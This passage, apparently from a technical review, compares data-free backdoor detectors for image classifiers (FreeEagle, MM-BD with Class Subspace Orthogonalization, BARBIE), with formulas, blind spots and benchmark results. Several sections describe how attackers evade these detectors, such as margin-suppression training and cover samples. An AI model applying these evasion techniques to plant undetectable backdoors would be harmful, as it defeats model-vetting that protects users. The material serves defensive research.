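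Even a clean network scores above zero, because some classes are naturally similar. Cats and dogs share many features, so a dog dummy gets some probability for "cat" even without a backdoor. In a clean VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, Fu and colleagues found a raised average for "cat" and a score of 0.962. A backdoor that turned birds into frogs gave a score of 3.681, but one that turned dogs into ships gave only 0.397, lower than the clean network's score.

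Now suppose the averages are (1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 8, 8, 9), where cats and dogs have 8 each and the backdoor's target has 9. Q1 is still 2, but Q3 is now 8, and M = (9 − 8)/(8 − 2), or about 0.17. The target's average is close to two that were already high, so no class stands out. If the target's average were 5, as it might be in the same network without the backdoor, Q3 would be 5 and M would be 1, so in this example the backdoor lowers the score.

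FreeEagle therefore flags unusually low scores as well as high ones, by using

M′ = |M − M_const|

M_const is the approximate score of a clean network. Fu and colleagues set it to 1.0 for colour pictures and 1.5 for greyscale ones. The defender flags a network if M′ exceeds a threshold, which has to be set using reference models. With M_const at 1.0, the scores of 5, 1 and 0.17 give M′ values of 4, 0 and 0.83.

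The correction creates a blind spot of its own. The table below keeps nine averages from the last example and changes only the target's.

| Target's average | M | M′ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (no backdoor) | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 14 | 1 | 0 |
| 20 | 2 | 1 |

As the backdoor's trace grows stronger, the score first falls below the clean value and then rises above it. A target class with an average of 14 is well above every other class, yet its network has the same M′ as the clean one. How often real backdoors score no higher than a clean network depends on how many similar classes the task has and how strong the bias is.

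The choice of M_const is also questionable. It depends only on the number of colour channels, although clean scores stay above zero because of similarity between classes. A dog-breed classifier and a vehicle classifier may well have different clean scores, even though both take colour pictures. The value for greyscale pictures comes from a single dataset, MNIST, so it may reflect handwritten digits more than greyscale pictures in general. A defender with clean networks for the same task could measure the right value, but a platform that receives a one-of-a-kind model has to rely on the preset one.

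### Results on patch triggers

Fu and colleagues trained 200 clean networks for each of the main combinations of dataset and network, and between 152 and 200 backdoored networks for each patch setting. The attacks had average success rates of at least 95.9%. The table gives the TPR at an FPR of at most 5%. It also includes ANP, which had the highest average TPR on source-specific patches among the other detectors they tested. ANP disturbs a network's neurons and flags the network if its accuracy drops sharply, so it needs clean pictures to measure accuracy.

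| Dataset and network | Classes | FreeEagle, source-agnostic | ANP, source-agnostic | FreeEagle, source-specific | ANP, source-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, GoogLeNet | 43 | 99% | 90% | 89% | 28% |
| ImageNet-R, ResNet-50 | 20 | 99% | 99% | 74% | 31% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 10 | 98% | 90% | 71% | 62% |
| MNIST, CNN-7 | 10 | 97% | 83% | 78% | 71% |

FreeEagle detected nearly all the source-agnostic patch backdoors on every architecture, including VGG-16 and CNN-7, where DF-TND did no better than chance. Fu and colleagues suggest that these backdoors leave a clear trace because a small patch activates few neurons, which must then connect strongly to the target class. They also put the trigger on a fifth of the training pictures and chose a separate threshold for each figure in the table, using networks with the same kind of backdoor.

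The source-specific results are lower but still far above those of Neural Cleanse. A source-specific backdoor only has to override the features of its source class, so the bias is weaker, and the column averages dilute it further. On CIFAR-10, FreeEagle missed 29% of the networks, although the trigger worked on 98% of the source-class pictures. The 89% on GTSRB comes from a narrower test. It used only two target classes, the speed limits of 100 and 120 km/h, while the CIFAR-10 test covered every pair of source and target classes.

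FreeEagle did much worse on patches when another group, Yu and colleagues, ran it as a baseline for DFBScanner. Their backdoored MNIST networks all had a white square as the trigger. FreeEagle detected 7 of the 20 and flagged 3 of the 22 clean networks. Neural Cleanse, which uses the training pictures, detected all 20 and flagged no clean network, so these backdoors were not especially well hidden.

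The network type may explain part of the gap between the detection rates of 97% and 35%. Yu's group used LeNet-5 and a network with two convolutional layers. Both are shallower than CNN-7, so cutting them near the middle leaves a short feature extractor and a short classifier part. Yu's group also poisoned 10% of the training data, half the share that Fu's group used. Either difference could weaken the bias that FreeEagle looks for, and the experiments do not separate their effects. Threshold choice is a less likely cause, since Yu's group tuned the thresholds for each combination of dataset and network. The 35% is a rough estimate from only 20 backdoored networks, but sampling error could hardly account for the gap.

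Fu and colleagues also conclude that FreeEagle works better on tasks with more classes, because an outlier is easier to identify among more numbers. The patch results only weakly support this. Source-agnostic detection is almost equally good on all datasets, and the source-specific TPR is lower on ImageNet-R, with 20 classes, than on MNIST, with 10. Each dataset also has its own network type, so the number of classes is not the only difference between them.

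A larger comparison does not show the pattern either. In *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran FreeEagle on networks with many kinds of trigger. It caught 26% of the backdoored networks on CIFAR-10 and 44% on GTSRB, but only 16% on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. The share of clean networks it wrongly flagged also fell, from 17% on CIFAR-10 to 7% on TinyImageNet, so a stricter threshold may account for part of the drop. This study shares several authors with the DFBScanner study and gives similar figures for FreeEagle, so the two are not independent replications.

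The way the network was trained may also matter. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026) reports, from a benchmark of more than 30,000 models, that existing data-free detectors fail on most pre-trained models. FreeEagle did catch 99% of Fu and colleagues' ResNet-50 networks with source-agnostic patches, which started from weights trained on ImageNet. But those networks were then trained to classify ImageNet-R, a subset of ImageNet, so the pre-training had already covered the same 20 classes. A platform more often receives models that someone has adapted to a new task.

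### Running time

FreeEagle needs two searches for each class, so its running time grows with the number of classes. Both Fu and colleagues and Yu and colleagues timed it on NVIDIA RTX 3090 graphics cards. The table shows the average time to inspect one network.

| Dataset | Classes | Fu and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 18 s | 6 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 81 s | 66 s |
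| ImageNet-R | 20 | 602 s | – |
| GTSRB | 43 | 1,058 s | 274 s |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | – | 1,778 s |

The running time also depends on the size of the classifier part, because every step of a search runs forwards and backwards through it. This is probably why CIFAR-10 takes longer than MNIST, although both have the same number of classes. Fu and colleagues report a time of about 20 seconds per class. At that rate, a network with 1,000 classes would take between five and six hours.

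These times are short for a method that compares every pair of source and target classes. On GTSRB, Neural Cleanse would need 1,806 searches to test every pair separately, while FreeEagle needs 86, because one pass of each class's dummy through the classifier part gives probabilities for all 43 classes. Even ordinary Neural Cleanse, with one search per class, took about ten hours on a GTSRB network in Fu's tests. DF-TND was about ten times faster than FreeEagle there, but it missed most of the backdoors.

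HTell, a detector by Yu and colleagues, does without the searches. It feeds random numbers into the head, the final block that turns features into class scores, and for most networks averages the probability of each class over many inputs. A backdoor tends to enlarge the region of latent representations that the head assigns to the target class, so random inputs should land there more often. In the main tests, HTell took about 13 milliseconds per network and had a TPR of 99% at an FPR of 2%, after its developers had set it up with 85 clean and 485 backdoored reference models. Because random numbers mix the features of all classes, a bias that appears only with cat features may be harder to detect this way than with FreeEagle's separate dummy for each class.

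### Few classes and training without augmentation

Fu and colleagues state two limits of the method, one of which is the number of classes, because quartiles mean little when v contains only a few numbers. With two classes, the upper half of v is just the larger number, so Q3 equals the maximum and M is 0 for every network, clean or backdoored. They propose replacing M with the range, max(v) − min(v), for such tasks, but leave this to future work.

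They consider the limit tolerable because labelled pictures are easier to collect when there are few classes. ABS, a detector that stimulates individual neurons to see whether they change the network's answer, needs only one clean picture per class, so two would be enough for a two-class task. Yet in their own tests, ABS caught only between 37% and 71% of the source-agnostic patches, even with 128 clean pictures. The argument also fits the rare-disease classifier poorly, because that classifier might well have only two classes, "disease" and "no disease", and the platform cannot get pictures of the disease.

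FreeEagle's other limit is that it separates clean from backdoored networks less well when the backdoored ones were trained without data augmentation, particularly if the backdoor is source-specific. Data augmentation randomly alters training pictures so that a network learns to cope with variation. In Fu's experiments, every network was trained on pictures with random changes to cropping, size, contrast and colour, and in most datasets some pictures were also mirrored.

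Fu and colleagues reply that skipping augmentation also makes the backdoor less usable and the network less accurate on its ordinary task. Whether this deters an attacker depends on how large these losses are. In their threat model, the attacker controls all of training and can leave augmentation out without effort, and a platform that has only the weights cannot check whether it was used.

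## MM-BD: looking for a class with an abnormally large margin

FreeEagle's result depends partly on where the defender cuts the network. MM-BD (maximum-margin-based backdoor detection) does not cut it. For each class, MM-BD searches for the image that the network assigns to that class with the largest possible margin, and it flags the network if one class reaches a far larger margin than the rest. FreeEagle instead stops its search early and measures the probability left over for the other classes.

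Wang, Xiang and colleagues presented the final version at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2024. In its abstract, which is the same as the preprint's, they claim that MM-BD detects backdoors with "arbitrary types of backdoor embeddings".

### Why a trigger should enlarge the margin

MM-BD is based on the argument by Wang, Xiang and colleagues that a backdoored network overfits to the trigger, and so responds to it much more strongly than to the features of an ordinary class. The trigger is the same, or nearly the same, in every poisoned picture, whereas photographs of birds show many species from different angles and in different light, so the network has to learn varied features to recognise a bird.

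Overfitting should raise the target's logit, because some neurons respond to the trigger with abnormally large activations. It should also lower the logits of the other classes, presumably because the trigger has to override features that favour the correct class. Both effects enlarge the target's margin.

To show that a backdoor can lower the other classes' logits, Wang and Xiang's group compared a clean CIFAR-10 network with a backdoored one whose trigger brightens a single pixel and whose target class is "deer". In each network they searched for the image with the highest "deer" logit, without trying to lower the other logits. Those logits still ended up much lower in the backdoored network. One pair of networks is weak evidence for a general effect, but it illustrates how the margin could reveal a backdoor that barely raises the target's own logit.

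Using the margin also helps with similar classes, which cause trouble for FreeEagle. In a clean network trained on TinyImageNet, an image with a very high "plunger" logit also had a high "drumstick" logit, possibly because the two objects look alike, so its margin was small. If many classes have a similar class like this, a class without one can look like an outlier and cause a false alarm. Maximizing the margin instead steers the image towards features that separate plungers from drumsticks, and most classes then reach fairly large margins.

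Wang and Xiang's group illustrated the claim with a small experiment on two-dimensional inputs. They drew 500 training points for each of three classes, spreading each class over many clusters to imitate the variety of natural pictures. They then added either 10 or 100 backdoor points with class 3 as the target. The trained networks classified about 91% of clean test points correctly, and the backdoors worked on 92% and 99% of triggered points. Plots of the margin over the whole plane show a much higher peak for class 3 than for the other classes, especially with 100 backdoor points. The plots don't include a clean network, so they don't show how high the peak for class 3 would have been without the backdoor.

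Training with differential privacy makes a harder test because it limits the influence of any single picture and should reduce overfitting. Five CIFAR-10 networks trained this way with a patch backdoor had smaller margins for all classes, but MM-BD still flagged all five. These networks classified only 58% of clean pictures correctly, compared with about 91% for normally trained networks, so an attacker would have little reason to upload one.

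### The derivation for a linear classifier

Wang, Xiang and colleagues also derive a bound for a linear classifier, in which each logit is a weighted sum of the pixels, g_c(x) = w_c·x. Suppose training succeeds on every picture, clean or poisoned, with a margin of at least τ. Let x_s be a clean picture of source class s, and let v be an additive trigger, so that the poisoned picture x_s + v has the label t. Then

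(w_t − w_s)·(x_s + v) ≥ τ

(w_s − w_t)·x_s ≥ τ

Adding these inequalities removes x_s and leaves

(w_t − w_s)·v ≥ 2τ

For example, suppose τ is 3, the source class is "cat" and the target class is "grey wolf". The "cat" logit is at least 3 above the "grey wolf" logit on a clean cat picture and at least 3 below it on a triggered one, so the trigger shifts the difference by at least 6. Wang and Xiang's group conclude that the target class's maximum margin is at least 2τ, while the training pictures guarantee only τ for the other classes.

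The algebra doesn't fully support this conclusion. The inequality compares the target only with a source class, but the margin subtracts the highest logit of any other class. If the attacker poisoned pictures from every other class, the inequality covers them all. With a single source class, some third class could have a higher logit than the target on the same input, and the target's margin would not be positive there.

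The bound also applies to an input made of the trigger alone, which for a brightening trigger is the trigger on a black background. An additive trigger has the same effect on every background in a linear classifier, but not necessarily in a deep network, whose training set contains no pictures of the trigger on black.

Even in a linear classifier, 2τ is only a lower limit, and ordinary classes may exceed it. If x_a and x_b are clean images of two ordinary classes a and b, the same addition gives (w_a − w_b)·(x_a − x_b) ≥ 2τ. Usually x_a − x_b is not a valid image because it contains negative pixel values, but the derivation does not rule out valid images on which class a has a margin of 2τ or more.

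Many additive triggers are small, which is a better reason to expect an outlier. One trigger in these experiments is a chessboard pattern that brightens every second pixel by 3 levels out of 255. The brightest possible chessboard is 85 times as strong, so a linear classifier would put the target's logit at least 170τ above the source's. Ordinary features already use much of the brightness range, so the search has less room to amplify them. This reasoning does not apply to patches, because a patch replaces pixels, often at full strength. For patches, and for deep networks in general, the support for MM-BD is experimental.

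### From 30 random images to a p-value

For each class c, MM-BD maximises

g_c(x) − max g_k(x), with the maximum taken over all classes k other than c

over all valid images x, meaning those with every pixel value between 0 and 1. The search starts from an image of random pixels. At each step it calculates how the margin depends on each pixel, changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the margin, and clips any value that has left the valid range. This procedure is called projected gradient ascent. It stops when the margin changes by less than 0.001% from one step to the next. Without clipping, the margin could grow indefinitely, since in a linear classifier doubling every pixel value doubles every margin.

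MM-BD runs this search from 30 random images per class and keeps the largest margin, r_c. The MM-BD paper cites a theorem about convex functions to argue that each search converges. But a deep network's margin can have many peaks, and a search may stop at a low one. Using more starting images makes it more likely that at least one search reaches a high peak.

Unlike Neural Cleanse, MM-BD searches without a mask or a penalty on pattern size, so it does not depend on how the attacker embeds the trigger. The image it produces may not resemble the trigger, so a defender learns which class is suspicious but not what sets off the backdoor.

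A ten-class network has ten margins. MM-BD sets aside the largest, r_max, and fits a Gamma distribution to the other nine. This is a distribution over positive numbers with two adjustable parameters, one for its shape and one for its scale. The fitted distribution is the null, a model of the margins that classes have when they are not the target of a backdoor. H₀(r) is the probability that a margin from the null is at most r. With K classes, the p-value is

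pv = 1 − H₀(r_max)^(K−1)

The p-value is 1 − H₀(r_max)^(K−1), the probability that at least one of K − 1 margins drawn independently from the null would exceed r_max. If the p-value is below 0.05, MM-BD flags the network and names the class with the largest margin as the target.

The exponent is needed because the largest of many ordinary margins tends to be higher than the largest of a few. The p-value is below 0.05 when H₀(r_max) exceeds 0.95^(1/(K−1)), which gives the following thresholds.

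| Classes | Margins used to fit the null | H₀(r_max) must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.9943 |
| 43 | 42 | 0.9988 |
| 200 | 199 | 0.9997 |

Suppose nine classes have margins of 14, 16, 18, 20, 20, 20, 22, 24 and 26. A Gamma distribution fitted to these has a mean of 20, and MM-BD flags the network if the tenth class has a margin above about 30. With the same fitted distribution but 200 classes, the margin would have to exceed about 35.

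Nine margins give little information about the top 0.6% of a distribution, so the threshold for ten classes depends heavily on the assumption that margins follow a Gamma distribution. Wang and Xiang's group state that the p-value is uniformly distributed when there is no attack, which would mean false alarms on 5% of clean networks. This is only approximately true, because the largest margin in a clean network comes from the same distribution as the others, and leaving it out of the fit shifts the estimated null distribution too low and makes the p-value too small. On CIFAR-10, MM-BD flagged 13% of the clean networks.

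In a two-class task, MM-BD has only one margin left for fitting the null distribution. One value cannot determine the distribution's two parameters, so MM-BD gives no usable p-value for a classifier that only distinguishes "disease" from "no disease". Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, three of MM-BD's four authors, had already written in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (2022) that existing detectors based on reverse engineering, a related approach, do not apply to two-class tasks.

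The null also fails if every class is a target, because the network then has no ordinary margins for comparison. Wang and Xiang's group trained ten CIFAR-10 networks in which each class was the target of its own patch and the source for another. Margin size still clearly separated these networks from ten clean ones, with an area under the detection curve up to an FPR of 25% of 0.247, out of a possible 0.25. To use this difference, a defender needs a fixed margin threshold, and setting one requires prior knowledge of how large margins are in clean networks.

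### Patch results and running time

The patches in the main experiments cover 3×3 pixels, or 5×5 on TinyImageNet, and consist of either random noise or a single colour. For CIFAR-10, the attackers poisoned 500 pictures, or 1% of the training set, far less than the 20% that Fu and colleagues poisoned to test FreeEagle. The table shows the share of backdoored networks for which each detector raised an alarm and named the correct target. Each figure is based on 30 networks, or 10 for TinyImageNet.

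| Dataset and network | Patch | Source classes | MM-BD | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | noise | one | 90% | 93% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | noise | all others | 100% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | single colour | one | 77% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | single colour | all others | 100% | 77% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | noise | all others | 100% | 93% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | single colour | all others | 90% | 90% |
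| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | noise | ten | 90% | 80% |
| GTSRB, MobileNet | single colour | all others | 87% | 20% |

MM-BD used no clean images, while Neural Cleanse had ten per class on CIFAR-10 and one per class on the other datasets. Neural Cleanse's detection rates on CIFAR-10 also came with many more false alarms, since it flagged 43% of the clean networks. Wang, Xiang and colleagues also report high detection rates for most of their additive and blended triggers, but *Checkerboard* (2026) reports that MM-BD misses a clean-label attack on two datasets.

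The rows with one source class are a weak test of source-specific backdoors. The attackers relabelled pictures from a single class but used ordinary poisoning, without cover samples. Tang and colleagues had shown that a trigger planted this way also works on many pictures of other classes.

Each dataset in the table has its own network type, so the results do not show how much MM-BD depends on the architecture. *ArcGen* (2025), which introduces a rival detector, reports that MM-BD's AUC varied widely between architectures, even for patch backdoors. In networks trained on ImageNet pictures, it ranged from about 0.47, which is no better than guessing, to 0.94.

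The search is fast, as the average times per network on an RTX 3090 show.

| Dataset | Classes | MM-BD | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 27 s | 308 s |
| GTSRB | 43 | 37 s | 413 s |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 115 s | 800 s |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 503 s | 11,227 s |

FreeEagle took roughly two to four times as long on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, but with different networks, so the comparison is rough. Neural Cleanse took seven minutes on GTSRB here, compared with hours in Fu's experiments, so the network and settings can matter more than the choice of detector.

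### Speech, point clouds and intrinsic backdoors

MM-BD needs inputs that it can change by small amounts, but they do not have to be images. Wang and Xiang's group tested it on networks that recognise spoken commands, with each recording stored as 8,000 numbers. The trigger replaced 40 of these numbers, and the attackers poisoned 10% of the training data. MM-BD flagged all ten backdoored networks and none of the ten clean ones.

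MM-BD did less well on point clouds, which represent an object as a set of points in space. The trigger was a small group of extra points, such as a ball carried by a pedestrian might produce. MM-BD found seven of the ten backdoored networks and wrongly flagged two of the ten clean ones. Text is harder still, because a word cannot change by a small amount. The researchers suggest replacing gradient ascent with another search method, such as a genetic algorithm, but do not test this.

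They attribute the weaker result on point clouds to intrinsic backdoors. The overfitting argument assumes that ordinary classes have varied features and that only the trigger is the same in every example. But in some clean classes, nearly all members share a feature. A network can learn to rely on that feature so heavily that adding it to other inputs changes their predicted class, as a trigger would, although nobody planted it. Earlier experiments had found such patterns in clean point-cloud networks.

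An intrinsic backdoor can cause a false alarm by giving its class an abnormally large margin. It can also hide a planted backdoor. In the ten-class example above, a target with a margin of 35 gives a p-value of about 0.002. If one of the three clean classes with a margin of 20 had a margin of 33 instead, the fitted null would widen, the p-value would rise to about 0.1, and MM-BD would pass the network. If that class had a margin above 35, the detector would treat it as the possible target and include the real target in the null.

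Wang, Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that an intrinsic backdoor is hard to tell from a planted one, and that how to do so in general is an open problem. The distinction may matter less to someone using a classifier than to someone measuring how well detectors work, since anyone who discovers a strong intrinsic pattern could misuse it too. But a platform deciding whether to accuse an uploader of tampering needs to know which kind it has found.

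### Attackers who reduce the margin on purpose

An attacker who controls training can try to evade MM-BD by reducing the margin it measures. Wang and Xiang's group further trained a backdoored CIFAR-10 network with an extra loss term that penalises the target class's maximum margin. In each round, they searched for the image with the largest target margin, then adjusted the weights to reduce that margin while trying to preserve the ordinary task and the backdoor. A strong enough penalty stopped MM-BD from flagging the network, but it moderately reduced attack success and clean accuracy.

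A stronger version also raises the margins of other classes, so that the target class is not the only one with a large margin. The resulting network had a p-value of 0.34, well above the threshold. Its backdoor worked on 96% of triggered pictures, and its clean accuracy was 88.8%, compared with about 91% for ordinary networks.

Wang, Xiang and colleagues stress how much computing time these attacks take. One pass through the training data took 62 minutes for the simpler version and 642 minutes for the stronger one, while ordinary training with 60 passes took 35 minutes. But a single pass can be enough, and less than eleven hours of computing is not much for someone who plans to distribute a backdoored model. The conference reviewers' concerns included MM-BD's lack of robustness to such attackers and its false alarms on datasets with few classes. The paper also proposes disabling a detected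 backdoor by limiting neuron activations, which requires clean pictures.

### Class Subspace Orthogonalization

*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025), which shares two authors with MM-BD, proposes a remedy for strong clean classes. Yang et al. observe that the target's margin comes partly from the trigger and partly from the class's own features, whereas any other class's margin comes only from its own features. If the search could not use a class's own features, ordinary classes would have small margins, but the target would keep the part due to the trigger.

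Class Subspace Orthogonalization (CSO) therefore adds a penalty to MM-BD's search. The defender collects ten clean pictures of each class and computes their latent representations at the last convolutional layer. For each class, CSO then learns a mask that weights each latent feature between 0 and 1. The classifier part should be able to recognise the class from the features the mask keeps, but not from the rest.

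With these masks, the search for class c maximises

margin of class c on x − λ·C_c(x)

C_c(x) is the average cosine similarity between the latent representation of the searched image x and the masked representations of the clean pictures of class c. Negative similarities count as zero. Yang and colleagues set λ to 400, so an average similarity of 0.5 gives a penalty of 200. An image that reaches a large "cat" margin by activating the usual cat features has a high similarity and loses much of its score. A trigger for "cat" should activate other features and avoid most of the penalty.

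They support this with a linear model in which an ordinary class's weight vector is a sum of that class's training images with non-negative coefficients. If the search may use only inputs orthogonal to all those images, the class's logit is exactly zero. The target class's weight vector also includes a poisoned image from another class, so its logit can still be positive. In real training, the update rule for a class's final-layer weights also subtracts multiples of other classes' images, so an ordinary class's logit need not be zero.

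Yang and colleagues tested CSO on backdoors made with about the lowest poisoning rate that still gave a high attack success rate. For the CIFAR-10 patches, this was 0.1%, or 50 of 50,000 pictures. They also introduced a "mixed-label" attack, which adds cover samples. In these experiments, it used as many cover samples as relabelled pictures. The table shows the share of trials in which each detector flagged a patch backdoor and identified its target.

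| Dataset | Source classes | Cover samples | MM-BD | MM-BD with CSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | all others | no | 82% | 92% |
| CIFAR-10 | one | no | 66% | 96% |
| CIFAR-10 | one | yes | 40% | 70% |
| GTSRB | all others | no | 52% | 78% |
| GTSRB | seven | no | 70% | 92% |
| GTSRB | seven | yes | 40% | 58% |
| TinyImageNet, 40 classes | all others | no | 96% | 98% |
| TinyImageNet, 40 classes | seven | no | 96% | 100% |
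| TinyImageNet, 40 classes | seven | yes | 60% | 66% |

CSO raised the detection rate in every row and reduced false alarms, from 14% to 4% of trials on clean CIFAR-10 networks and by 10 points on each of the other datasets. Each figure comes from ten networks, with five runs per network, so small differences could be due to chance, but the 30-point gain for patches with one source class is harder to explain that way.

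The results with cover samples weaken the claim that MM-BD works with any number of source classes. Without cover samples, the CIFAR-10 patch attack with one source class also sent 54% of triggered pictures from other classes to the target. Cover samples lowered this to 25%, and MM-BD's detection rate fell from 66% to 40%. The weakness remained with CSO: when the attackers raised the cover samples from 0.1% to 0.3% of the training data, the detection rate of MM-BD with CSO fell from 70% to 46%. At 0.3%, only 12% of triggered pictures from other classes reached the target, but the attack still succeeded on 89% of triggered source-class pictures.

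The effect of cover samples was even larger on other architectures. MM-BD found 68% of the patch backdoors in VGG-16 and 42% in a vision transformer, a type of network that processes a picture as a sequence of small squares. With cover samples, it found none in either. CSO raised detection to 36% in VGG-16 and 20% in the vision transformer.

CSO also helped with most complex triggers. On CIFAR-10, for example, it raised MM-BD's detection rate for blended triggers with one source class from 52% to 84%. Some of MM-BD's failures in these tests are due to the low poisoning rates. On one clean-label attack, its detection rate without CSO was 30% when the attackers poisoned 5% of the training data and 78% when they poisoned 10%.

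CSO depends on a difference between the latent features of the trigger and those of the target class. Yang and colleagues tried to remove that difference by making the trigger from crops of a dog's face and choosing "dog" as the target class. Even when the crops were blended in at a ratio of 0.8, MM-BD with CSO detected the backdoor in 90% of trials. They don't report a result for MM-BD alone on this attack, so it is unknown how much CSO contributed. Another attack trains the network to make triggered and clean representations indistinguishable. MM-BD alone detected none of these backdoors, and adding CSO raised the detection rate to 40%.

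MM-BD with CSO is no longer data-free, because CSO needs clean, labelled pictures of every class to learn the masks and calculate the penalty. A defender who uses it therefore needs much the same data as one who uses Neural Cleanse. On CIFAR-10, five pictures per class worked almost as well as ten. With one per class, CSO still caught 84% of the patch backdoors that had one source class and no cover samples, but it raised false alarms in 30% of trials on clean networks, about twice the rate of MM-BD alone.

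Blurring the pictures or changing their colours made almost no difference, and mislabelling 30% of them lowered the detection rate for the same patches only from 96% to 90%. A platform could therefore use rough photographs from the web for everyday objects, but it would still have none for the rare disease. FreeEagle's dummy representations, which come from the weights alone, may not work as a substitute, because the target's dummy could contain trigger features and the penalty would then suppress the signal that MM-BD needs.

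## BARBIE: measuring which latent representation wins when two are mixed

FreeEagle and MM-BD search for an input for each class separately and then compare the outputs. BARBIE compares classes directly, two at a time. Like FreeEagle, it cuts the network at a separation layer. It then mixes the latent representations of two classes and measures how much of one it takes to change the classifier part's output. Zhang and colleagues presented it at the NDSS security conference in February 2025. They wanted a measure that still works after an attacker has defeated methods based on distances or clusters by moving triggered and clean representations close together.

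### The relative competition score

Suppose the classifier part assigns the latent representation v_b to class b and v_k to class k. A mixture with a share β of v_k is

(1 − β)·v_b + β·v_k

The relative competition score, RCS(b→k), is the smallest β at which the classifier part assigns the mixture to k. A higher score means that v_b has more influence on the classification, since the mixture must contain a larger share of v_k before the result changes to k.

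The score has a simple formula if there are only two classes and the classifier part is linear. Let m_b be the margin by which v_b favours class b, and m_k the margin by which v_k favours class k. In the mixture, the logit of k minus the logit of b is

β·m_k − (1 − β)·m_b

This reaches zero at β = m_b/(m_b + m_k). If v_b has a margin of 4 and v_k a margin of 6, the score is 4/10 = 0.40. If v_b also contains trigger features that raise its margin to 12, the score becomes 12/18, or about 0.67, so v_k has to make up two thirds of the mixture before the answer changes.

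The score depends only on the ratio of the margins, so multiplying every logit by the same factor leaves it unchanged. This avoids DF-TND's problem with its logit threshold. The scores in the two directions add up to 1, so two evenly matched representations score 0.5 each way.

In a real network with more than two classes, a third class can have the highest logit for part of the way between v_b and v_k, so k may need a larger share of the mixture. The classifier part usually also contains ReLUs, so the logits may not change linearly, and the defender has to find β by testing mixtures.

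### Why a backdoor can raise the score or lower it

Zhang and colleagues first tried the score on real pictures. They trained a clean VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and one backdoored VGG-16 for each of four attacks, then drew 100 sets of ten pictures, one from each class. For the backdoored networks, they replaced the target-class pictures with triggered ones. They averaged RCS(b→k) over all other classes k to measure how hard class b is to displace. The target was class 0 and, in the source-specific attack, the source was class 5.

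For comparison, the clean network's two averages were 0.52 and 0.44. A source-agnostic patch raised the target class's average to 0.65, and a source-specific patch lowered the source class's average to 0.32. A sample-specific trigger lowered the target class's average to 0.17, and an attack designed to remove latent separability lowered it to 0.35. In the linear formula, a score of 0.65 means v_b has nearly twice the margin of v_k, and a score of 0.17 means v_b has about a fifth of v_k's margin.

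A source-agnostic trigger has to override the content of any picture, so its representation should be hard to displace. A sample-specific trigger has to work on one picture and fail on others. In an example from Zhang and colleagues' slides, one stop sign's trigger makes the network classify it as "turn right" but has no such effect on another stop sign. Mixing in another picture's representation resembles moving the trigger to that picture, so a small share may be enough to switch the backdoor off. Zhang and colleagues call these two properties effectiveness and concealment.

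The source-specific result is harder to explain. Zhang and colleagues say that the trigger easily affects representations of the source class but not those of other classes. This directly accounts for only one of the nine scores in the average, the one against the target. If that score fell from 0.44 to 0 and the other eight stayed at 0.44, the average would be 0.39, still well above 0.32. So ordinary classes must also displace the source class more easily than in the clean network. This fits Fu and colleagues' argument for FreeEagle, in which they expect backdoor training to weaken the influence of the source class's own features. But the comparison uses only one network of each kind, so part of the drop may be ordinary variation between networks.

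### Two artificial representations for each class

The test on real pictures used triggered inputs. BARBIE needs none, because it constructs representations by optimisation, much as FreeEagle constructs its dummies. For each class k, it first looks for an ordinary representation, a list of numbers v that minimises

L(f_c(v), k)

Here f_c is the classifier part, and the loss L shrinks as f_c's confidence in class k grows. If k is a backdoor's target class, the search can reach high confidence through the class's normal features, the trigger's features, or both, so the trigger may contribute little to the result.

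BARBIE then looks for an isolated representation, which also makes the other classes unlikely. It minimises

L(f_c(v), k) − α/(m − 1) · Σ L(f_c(v), j), with the sum over all classes j other than k

where m is the number of classes. The weight α is 0.5 in the main experiments.

The extra term matters most once the network is confident. Suppose L is the cross-entropy, class k has a probability of 0.99, and the other nine classes share the rest equally. Raising 0.99 to 0.999 lowers the ordinary loss by only 0.009, but it also cuts the probability of every other class to a tenth, which lowers the isolated version's total by a further 1.15. The isolated search therefore strongly favors features that suppress the other classes. Trigger features should do this well, because the attacker trained the network to let them override other classes' features. This is similar to MM-BD's search for the largest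 margin, but BARBIE searches for a latent representation.

To compute RCS(b→k), BARBIE mixes the isolated representation of b with the ordinary representation of k. In the linear example, a target's ordinary representation might have a margin of 4 and its isolated representation a margin of 12, so using the isolated one would raise the score from 0.40 to 0.67. The method works if this step strengthens the target more than it strengthens ordinary classes. Zhang and colleagues warn that if α is too large, the network assigns the isolated representation to a different class, which causes false alarms.

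Neither formula penalizes the length of v, whereas FreeEagle does. If the classifier part is linear and has no biases, doubling v_b also doubles m_b, so the score can depend on how long each search runs. A fair comparison needs the same search settings for the suspicious network and the clean ones.

### From the matrix to an alarm

The scores for all ordered pairs of classes form a matrix, with 90 entries for ten classes and 1,806 for the 43 classes of GTSRB. BARBIE calculates four families of indicators from this matrix.

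| Family | What it contains | Number for ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| Single scores | every entry of the matrix | 90 |
| Averages | for each class, the average score for displacing it and the average score for displacing the others with it | 20 |
| Differences | for each class, the difference between its two averages | 10 |
| Statistics | mean, mode, range, standard deviation, coefficient of variation, skewness and kurtosis of all scores | 7 |

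The averages and differences should reveal a class that is unusually hard or easy to displace. BARBIE includes the statistics because, according to Zhang and colleagues, a backdoor also disturbs scores between classes not involved in the attack.

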